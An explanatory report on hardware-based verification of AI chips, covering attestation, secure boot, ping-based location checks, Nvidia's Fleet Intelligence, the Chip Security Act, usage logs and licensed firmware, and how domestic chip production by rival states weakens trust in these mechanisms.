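# Whether domestic AI chip production undermines hardware-based AI verification

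## What is hardware-based AI verification, and why does it matter who makes the chips?

Hardware-based AI verification means using AI chips, or devices attached to them, to check whether the people who run those chips follow agreed rules. A rule might cap the computing used to train a single model, or require safety tests before a developer releases a powerful model to millions of users. The verifier does the checking, and computer scientists call the other party the prover because it has to prove that it complied. When one government checks another, the prover is the inspected state.

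Hardware-based verification focuses on chips because they are physical. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border, whereas chips take up space, draw power and come from a handful of suppliers. Rules aimed at high-end AI chips for data centres would also leave nearly all other computing unaffected, because these chips made up less than 0.00025% of the chips the industry produced in 2023.

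Counting chips is not enough, though. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that training a useful model and training one for crime take the same machines and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. Nuclear inspectors can at least take samples of the uranium, but an inspector can't tell what a server is doing by looking at it and has to rely on data from the machine itself. That data depends in turn on the firm that built the machine.

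### The firms behind an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100, are the most familiar, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Making AI chips takes four steps and very specialised tools, and a few firms dominate each step and the supply of tools.

A company first designs the circuits and writes the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip before any user's program runs. The four largest designers, measured by how much of the scarce components they use, are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American, according to the research group Epoch AI. A factory then fabricates the processor by printing the circuits onto silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at the advanced 5- and 3-nanometre generations,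 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

The processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to supply data fast enough. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron dominate the HBM market. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, reported that Samsung took 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix had 50%, but the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Memory is also the most expensive component. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that memory's share of component spending on the four American designers' chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

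Packaging joins the processor to stacks of memory. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity. Chip factories depend on manufacturing tools, above all the Dutch firm ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns.

This concentration shaped the early American proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reasoned that because a few allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, only those countries would have to coordinate for every leading chip to carry verification features. Domestic substitution is the replacement of foreign AI chips with chips designed and, as far as possible, manufactured at home. It weakens the allies' control of fabrication,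 memory, packaging and tools, which determines how many chips a state can get, and their control of design, which determines what those chips report and to whom. A state can gain one kind of control without the other. For example, if a national champion designs a chip and TSMC fabricates it, the chip carries the champion's firmware, but the supply still depends on Taiwan.

### How a chip proves what it runs

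A signing key is a secret number that a chip or its maker uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public number can check that a message came from the holder of the secret number and that nobody altered it on the way.

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a chip in a distant data centre runs version 7 of its firmware, the version that keeps the records an agreement requires. O'Gara and colleagues describe the basic procedure. A security module inside the chip creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the module, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. Later, the verifier sends the chip a new random number, which prevents it from reusing an old answer. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its loaded firmware, signs the fingerprint together with the random number, and sends back this signed statement, called an attestation. The verifier checks the signature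 against the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of version 7. If both match, the chip runs version 7.

Attestation lets the verifier check which firmware is running, while secure boot restricts which firmware can run. The chip stores a public key in permanent memory and, each time it starts, checks that the firmware was signed with the matching private key. Without a valid signature, the chip either does not start or starts with reduced functionality. The data centre's owner can therefore buy, power and program the chip without being able to replace its record-keeping firmware with a version that keeps no records.

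Although the mathematics of signatures is solid, the verifier still has to trust that nobody kept a copy of the private key, that the chip measures the firmware it actually loaded, that it has no hidden second way to start, and that version 7 keeps the records. All of this depends on the chipmaker, which builds the security module, vouches that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip, and approves the firmware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the hardware vendor approves firmware in typical versions of secure boot, though they think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier by revoking the vendor's key. For usage records to mean anything, Shavit argues, chipmakers must sign only firmware that keeps them. Nvidia set a commercial precedent by using signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

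A verifier cannot easily correct a chipmaker's choices once the chips are made. Software updates can fix some firmware, but flaws in the silicon remain. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, about the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

American firms have no monopoly on any of this technology. The same paper lists Huawei with Nvidia and Google among the firms that have built or announced confidential computing, a set of features that includes secure boot and lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing it to each other. A Chinese chip can have a signing key and a locked start-up procedure, just as an American one can. The chips differ in which firm holds the approving key and which government can give that firm orders.

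The main proposals build on these parts:

- A location check times a chip's signed reply to a server in a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be.
- A usage log is a signed record of a chip's activity, which an inspector can compare with what the owner declared.
- Licensed firmware slows or stops a chip once a signed, expiring permit runs out and nobody renews it.

In each case, the owner must be unable to read the private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls key extraction the main security issue for location checks, because someone with the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

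### Three purposes

In March 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard, developed the idea of checking AI training through the chips into a detailed plan, in which chips would occasionally save traces of the models they train. The plan was meant to let governments oversee their own companies and each other. It relied on a concentrated supply chain. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could then make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and Shavit expected other countries to notice a new one by tracking sales of lithography equipment.

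In January 2024 two American institutions shifted the emphasis to export controls. CNAS presented enforcing them as the promising near-term use and international agreements as a later one. Ten days later RAND, a policy research organisation, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on mechanisms for limiting the uses of US-designed chips. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, promised technical ways to exempt chips from two American export-control categories. The literature then turned towards rival states. Scher and Thiergart suggested reading their November 2024 report as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could check each other under a bilateral agreement.

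The same chip features thus serve purposes that draw on quite different kinds of power.

**Export-control enforcement** is one-sided. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and wants to know whether the chips it allows to be exported end up with forbidden users. It can require American designers to build in a location check or a licence, and buyers with no other supplier will accept those terms. This is the only purpose that one country can sustain by controlling supply. It is also the most exposed to domestic substitution, because buyers who can get a good chip at home can refuse the terms.

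**Domestic regulation** relies on law, so a government can fine or prosecute companies on its own territory and require them to keep records, regardless of who made their chips. Domestic chip production may even help. Beijing, for example, can order Huawei to change its firmware but lacks that power over Nvidia.

**Mutual verification between rivals** depends on consent, and each state both inspects and is inspected. American dominance of chip design could never have supplied the trust this requires. Suppose a chip in an American data centre was designed in America and runs firmware that an American company approved. A Chinese verifier who receives its attestation has to consider a possibility Shavit raised in 2023, that the maker and the operator could collude on firmware with a back door that switches the records off. Beijing would face this problem today if it tried to check American data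 centres, even if China made no AI chips. Chinese production gives Washington the same problem when it checks Chinese data centres.

The purposes also differ in how the other side is likely to behave. A smuggler may not care who finds out that he has broken open a controlled chip, but a state inside an agreement wants to look compliant. Shavit therefore assumed that the prover would cheat only if it could hide the cheating, and that an outright refusal to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt.

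The purposes overlap in one respect. Scher and Thiergart observe that if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and tight protection of its models, it could govern the most advanced AI through domestic regulation alone, without an international agreement, at least for a while. If a rival makes enough good chips of its own, the United States loses that option, and mutual verification becomes both more necessary and harder.

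### The case against, step by step

The claim that domestic chip production undermines hardware-based verification comes down to this argument:

1. Verification through a chip's own features works only if the chip's maker cooperates, by protecting the keys and signing only firmware that reports truthfully.
2. A state that gets its AI chips from its own makers need not let them cooperate, and no foreign government can order them to.
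3. The states that a verifier would most want to check, above all China, have such makers, or soon will, and in sufficient numbers.
4. Hardware-based verification therefore fails where it matters most.

Short versions of the argument tend to leave out step 3, which is a claim about factories and output. One kind of reply disputes that step by arguing that a state whose own industry cannot get enough memory or fabricate enough good processors will still want foreign chips, which come with foreign keys and firmware.

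There are two other replies to step 1. First, engineers could monitor the chip from outside, using devices that both sides have vetted, instead of relying on the chip's own features. Baker and colleagues propose taps on the cables between chips and sensors that measure power use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme that combines special-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, and judges it possible within a few years given serious effort. Second, a verifier could examine the chip and its design closely enough that it wouldn't have to trust the maker. Shavit favoured open-source designs for the security module for this reason.

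One can accept step 2 and still reply, on political grounds, that little follows from it. A state that doesn't have to cooperate may still choose to, because it wants assurances about its rival and will have to give something in return.

Others dispute the words "where it matters most" in step 4. An exporter trying to stop smuggling wants to locate its own chips, and Huawei's production does not make an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian warehouse harder to find.

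Domestic factories also create a problem that the four steps don't cover. A verifier can attach a sensor only to a chip it knows about, and Scher and Thiergart would find chips mainly by tracking them from the factory. If the inspected state owns the factory, the first count of the chips comes from that state.

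## How can a chip prove where it is, and which chips can be checked today?

Governments want to locate AI chips mainly because of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, but traders have kept getting them in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the rated computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, about the bottom of the range. Higher figures rely on inferences about undetected smuggling.

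Between its designer and its user, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, as the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

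The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces American export controls, relies on tips, trade data, intelligence and occasional visits abroad. Chips that could prove their location would give BIS a list of places to look.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification combines the signed messages described earlier with a stopwatch. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, developed the idea for this use. A check has four steps:

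1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number, the challenge, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Because the signal has to go out and come back, the distance *d* between server and chip obeys

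d ≤ v·t / 2

where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* the round-trip time. If the reply takes 10 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A 10 ms reply shows that the chip isn't on Hainan or anywhere else in southern China, though it doesn't show that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur.

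In practice, cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays lengthen *t* and make the circle around the server larger than necessary, so they never make a chip look closer than it is. A careful verifier would still allow for links faster than fibre. Microwave signals travel through air at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 ms could be up to 1,500 km away, which is still well short of Hainan.

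The test works because an operator can add delay but can't remove it. Nobody can sign the random number before it arrives, and no signal travels faster than light. A chip on Hainan therefore needs about 20 ms to answer a challenge from Singapore over fibre, however good its owner's equipment. Using a decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the challenge doesn't shorten the delay, since the message still has to travel to Hainan and back.

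A fast reply can confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. If a reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Guangzhou. The chip may be in China, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* therefore describes the test as a way to rule out that a chip is further away than it should be.

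Using more servers helps if some of them are close to the chip. The chip must lie inside every server's circle, so a few fast replies can confine it to a small area. If the verifier treats each delay as an estimate of distance, an operator could shift the chip's apparent position across a border by delaying replies to some servers more than others. Treating each delay only as an upper limit on distance avoids this, because added delay then only widens the circle and makes the result less useful to the operator.

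Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the bound on the chip's distance, so precision depends on short, fast connections. An accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) requires a reply in about a third of a millisecond. Detecting smuggling usually requires much less accuracy. IAPS examined how to tell chips in Japan from chips in China and estimated that a suitable system would cost under $1 million.

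### What the stopwatch takes on trust

The formula gives a maximum distance to whatever holds the private key, which may not be the chip. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could use it to answer for that chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by measurable traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If the method also worked across many thousands of chips and resisted deliberate imitation, a location check would depend less on how well the maker had protected its keys.

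Location checks also fail for chips with no network connection, which can't reply. A verifier will notice the missing replies only if it has a list of the chips that should respond. An exporter can compile this list from its sales records.

Signals from an Ascend chip are subject to the same speed limit as signals from an H100, but a chip's ability to sign its reply depends on its maker. According to AI Frontiers, a firmware update could add this ping check to existing chips. Nvidia could issue one for its GPUs, but Huawei would have to issue one for Ascend chips.

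Servers are harder to place and protect when rival states check each other. To enforce export controls, the United States can put servers in Singapore, Tokyo or Dubai, near the places where it allows chips to go. But to confirm that a declared site in inland China still held its chips, a verifier would need a server on Chinese soil, within perhaps a few dozen kilometres of the site, and some way to stop the host from tampering with it. China would need the same kind of access and protection to check a site in Virginia.

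### How the ping compares with other methods

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a comparison of ways to locate exported chips. Feldgoise described the results in the interview with Tavenner. The team reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
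- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation mechanisms, which use satellite signals (GPS), the networks a chip connects to, or ping times

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets these criteria.

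To compare pings with physical inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. With so many scenarios, the ranking is unlikely to depend on a single assumption about costs or smuggling rates. But it measures only cost-effectiveness, and the more cost-effective method could still miss many smuggled chips. Feldgoise says that the deterrent effect is unknowable and that pings have serious limitations. CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

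Some of those limitations are physical. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure that location checks can be accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. For instance, a ping might not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. That matters if the two countries have different export rules, but it matters little for detecting a chip in Shenzhen.

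Remote use is the larger gap in location checks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a regulator may want to verify: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. Pings address only location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. It would pass the location check either way. A Chinese developer who can rent computing power abroad has less need to smuggle chips, which is why the Commerce Department has also issued rules on remote access.

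### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia runs the largest location check in use. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. At the time, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). By November 2026, Nvidia had started requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

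On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement came days before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify in Congress. Bloomberg saw it as a departure from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

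According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses communication delays and server telemetry, the operating data that machines report about themselves. The delays provide the same kind of evidence as a ping test. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The operators therefore hold the location records, and BIS sees them during an audit. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times. Voltgrid News also found that the announcement gives no start date, list of chip models or penalty for operators that decline.

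Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equivalent to roughly 2.5% of the about 4 million that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, according to the figure that Baker and colleagues use. Its strongest evidence comes from attestation. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the older H100.

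The requirement also reaches legitimate operators before it reaches smugglers. An established neocloud in Malaysia has a business to protect and will probably install the tool, but a shell company that buys servers to resell across the border doesn't have to present itself as a neocloud. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which may catch some of these buyers. When legitimate operators account for their chips, there are also fewer left to trace. O'Gara and colleagues argue that operators benefit too, because a reliable location report lets them show cheaply that they have diverted nothing.

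### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its own policy at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty for every exporter of controlled AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the bill in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill required "chip security mechanisms" on products in export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090 before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

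The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. This requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and cover only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The deadlines are longer than those in the May 2025 text, a change Rehman attributes to industry pressure.

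The committee defines a mechanism broadly enough to include both pings and periodic audits of the buyer's site, and Commerce would choose among the options. The act could therefore take full effect without any chip ever signing a reply to a ping. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill doesn't require the audits to be surprise visits, so an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming could move chips out or bring borrowed ones in.

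The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the story rests on Foster's word. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, because less than three weeks after Foster's interview it told a whole class of overseas customers to run a location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool shows that a chipmaker can collect location data from cooperative customers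 at scale, but not that the system would hold up against a determined smuggler, which was part of the industry's doubt.

The other main objection is security. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the act as building an "attack surface", the points where an intruder might get into a system. Code that answers messages from outside is one such point, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that carries it. Tech Policy Press also warns of new vulnerabilities and adds that operators could fake their locations.

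The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the software would confirm a chip's approximate region and reveal nothing about the models, data or computations on it. Chip operators already collect more sensitive information, such as each GPU's power use and temperature. The bill also rules out requiring kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The Center adds that sites without an internet connection could use on-site audits, and that companies, not the government, would do the checking.

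These replies address the software's purpose, but not Dalton's worry about flaws in its code. A short program that signs a number is easier to secure than a remote shutdown system, but it still has to be written well. The limit on kill switches addresses a different fear, that location checks could lead to stronger controls. That fear has some basis in the early proposals. In 2024, IAPS suggested that regulators might one day use on-chip mechanisms to lock or slow chips in restricted places. The same fear is one reason for Chinese suspicion of American chips.

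The bill's best chance of becoming law is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach to it three export-control measures aimed at China. Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. R Street objects that using the defence bill has inhibited debate on the proposal.

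On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for several bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members want in the year-end package. Negotiators expected to release the final text that month, so the act was still a proposal. Nvidia's customers were then checking locations only because Nvidia told them to.

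### Whose chips the duties reach

Both the act and Nvidia's policy work through American companies that sell chips abroad. Whether they cover a chip depends on who designed it, where it is and who operates it.

| Chips | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act, in the March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs at overseas neoclouds | Mandatory, with no start date yet | Applies to controlled models |
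| Nvidia GPUs at other overseas sites | Optional under the November policy | Applies to controlled models |
| Controlled AMD chips sold abroad | Does not apply | Applies |
| Google's and Amazon's own chips in the United States | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Google's and Amazon's own chips sent abroad | Does not apply | Applies to controlled models |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Does not apply | No practical reach |

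The act's duties apply when someone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. They would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner, or one smuggled into China years ago that now runs offline.

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. The lack of a check on Google's and Amazon's chips inside the United States hardly matters for export enforcement, because those chips haven't been exported. It would matter a great deal under an agreement between rivals, because a Chinese verifier would want to know about Google's processors in Iowa as much as Nvidia's GPUs in Texas. Neither the act nor Fleet Intelligence would require any American owner to prove to China where its chips are.

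American location checks don't cover Huawei's chips because the company doesn't need an American export licence to sell an Ascend chip in Shanghai, and wouldn't need Nvidia's tool to sell the same chip to a data centre in Malaysia. An American server could send that chip a challenge, but it couldn't identify which chip had answered unless Huawei had built in a key and shared the public half.

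## How would usage logs and licensed firmware work, and what do they need from the maker?

A chip can pass every location check while training a model that an agreement forbids. Usage logs and licensed firmware would cover what the chip does as well as where it is. Both require more from the chipmaker than a location check does, because the maker's firmware has to do much more than sign a number.

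### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit's 2023 plan for logging AI chips uses the weights in a chip's memory as evidence of how a model was trained. Weights are the billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Developers split a large model's weights across many chips, so at any moment during training, each chip holds part of the unfinished model in its high-bandwidth memory. A run with different data or settings would almost certainly have produced different numbers.

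Shavit proposes the following steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its piece of the weights to storage that the owner controls.
2. The firmware computes a short fingerprint of the copy and saves it on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
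4. An inspector later picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks the owner for the matching transcripts.
5. The two sides re-run parts of the training on computers they both trust, to check that the transcript really leads to the saved weights.

A genuine transcript shows how much computing the run used and what data went into it. The snapshots are randomly timed because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Nobody can reconstruct a model from a fingerprint, so the owner's secrets stay protected.

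Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses half of them for such a run for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate Shavit uses, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold at least one. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the run with probability 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.475. The probability that *s* inspections all miss it is

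(1 − 0.475)^*s*

which falls below 10% after four inspections. If the run used only 1% of the company's chips, inspectors would need to check about 240.

Shavit estimated that it would take about 232 inspectors to have a 90% chance of catching, within a month, any training run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if nothing else changed. Larger training runs are easier to catch. With 10 million chips, Shavit estimated about 77,000 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but only about 6,000 for a run 13 times as large.

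Firmware can't easily detect whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging at first. The plan's guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor, and better inspections wouldn't close this gap.

### From snapshots to workload certificates

Baker and colleagues' 2025 RAND working paper extends the idea: the operator would declare each job when loading it, and trusted firmware would check the declaration while the job runs. The result would be a workload certificate, a signed record of what code, model and data a chip processed.

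In the scheme Baker and colleagues outline, a developer loading a job onto, say, 10,000 chips declares whether the job trains a model or uses a finished one, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The chips' firmware and operating system then compare the declaration with what the code does. During training, chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, so the numbers the developer declares as weights should be involved in those exchanges. The software can also check that the model meets the agreed rules, such as having passed a required safety test. Finally, the chips sign the certificate.

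The verifier doesn't need to see the model, because the software can either check the job on the spot and report only the result, or sign a log for later tests under confidential computing. Comparing the declaration with the actual job is the difficult part, because a developer could disguise weights as ordinary data. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, although developers have released a limited open-source version of workload certificates.

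Even a perfect certificate covers only its own job. A developer could run a forbidden job and never hand over its certificate, so the verifier also needs a way to notice missing ones. Baker and colleagues suggest several:

- **A secure counter** on the chip goes up by one with each certificate and can never go down. If the counter stands at 212 and the owner hands over 211 certificates, one is missing.
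- **Compute accounting** compares the computing a site could have done with what its operator declared. If 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, they provided 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates add up to 6 million, the owner has to explain the other 1.2 million.
- **A licence** can make a chip lose performance unless the verifier confirms that its certificates have arrived.

The counter is the simplest of these, but it relies on the same firmware that writes the certificates. If the maker built that firmware to leave certain jobs out of the certificates, it can leave them out of the counter too. Compute accounting is harder to falsify when the total running time comes from a separate source, such as power meters outside the chip.

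### A licence that runs out

With a usage log, people have to decide how to respond, but with offline licensing, the chip itself stops working properly when its licence expires. CNAS proposed in 2024 that chips carry an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much like a licence key for commercial software. The chip would not need a constant network connection, because its owner could deliver the licence as a small file.

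The most detailed early design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it asks for one and does no computing.
2. The owner sends the chip's device number to the regulator, by email if necessary.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a file containing the device number, a licence number and an allowance. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
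4. The chip checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the device number is its own, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
5. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The device number prevents an owner from using one licence on several chips, and the licence number prevents a chip from using the same licence twice. Petrie chose to count clock cycles because every AI chip can track them and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues explain that other designs could meter calculations, data transfers or energy.

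*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. Intel already sells a milder version, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor functions when the customer buys a licence.

### What happens when renewals stop

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 1,000 American chips that run at 1.75 billion cycles a second. A chip running continuously for 30 days uses about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles, so the regulator sets that as the allowance in each monthly licence. Because the allowance counts cycles rather than days, a chip running at half speed would take two months to use it up.

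The chips receive their licences on 1 June. On 11 June the owner secretly sells 200 of them to a smuggler, who has to switch them off to move them. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off, so the 200 chips won't compute for their new owner until they get new licences. A design that preserved the allowance would give them up to 20 more days of use.

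The Malaysian company could try to get around this by saving up unused licences, or by applying as if the chips had never left and forwarding the files. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes making each chip prove, with a signed statement, that it has used its previous licence before the regulator issues another. False applications are harder to stop, because the regulator has to find out that the chips have moved. It could learn this from an inspection, or by requiring a location check with each application. Once the regulator knows, it stops renewing the licences and the chips soon stop working.

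The same chips might instead belong to a state that leaves an agreement on 11 June. They stay switched on, so they run until the end of the month and then halt. With yearly licences, the state could have had almost a year of unrestricted computing. Shorter licences reduce that time but are harder to administer, and the chip has to store a record of every licence it has used. Petrie estimates that a chip's secure memory may have spare room for only tens or hundreds of records. Over five years, monthly licences would use 60 records and daily ones more than 1,800, plus one for every restart.

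This outcome depends on the departing state being unable to change the firmware. If a company in that state made the chips, the company can sign a version with no licence check, and the chips will keep running after June.

Chips already in use raise a related problem, because their owners would first have to install the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives work only on customers who want more American chips.

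### Where the maker comes in

In Petrie's design, the regulator signs the licences and the maker signs the firmware. The firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to check the regulator's signature. A maker could therefore replace that key and let someone else issue licences. Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to an older version of its firmware, but it would not block a new version that the maker has properly signed.

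Much of the checking of Nvidia's systems currently depends on Nvidia itself. Nvidia issues certificates to the separate security chips in these systems. The certificates lead back to Nvidia's own root certificate, and Nvidia supports no attestation certificates from anyone else. Before customers receive its switch trays, the units that connect its GPUs, Nvidia also installs the trays' signing keys. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a company service that reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid. Customers can check their GPUs' firmware using Nvidia's attestation service and its list of reference fingerprints.

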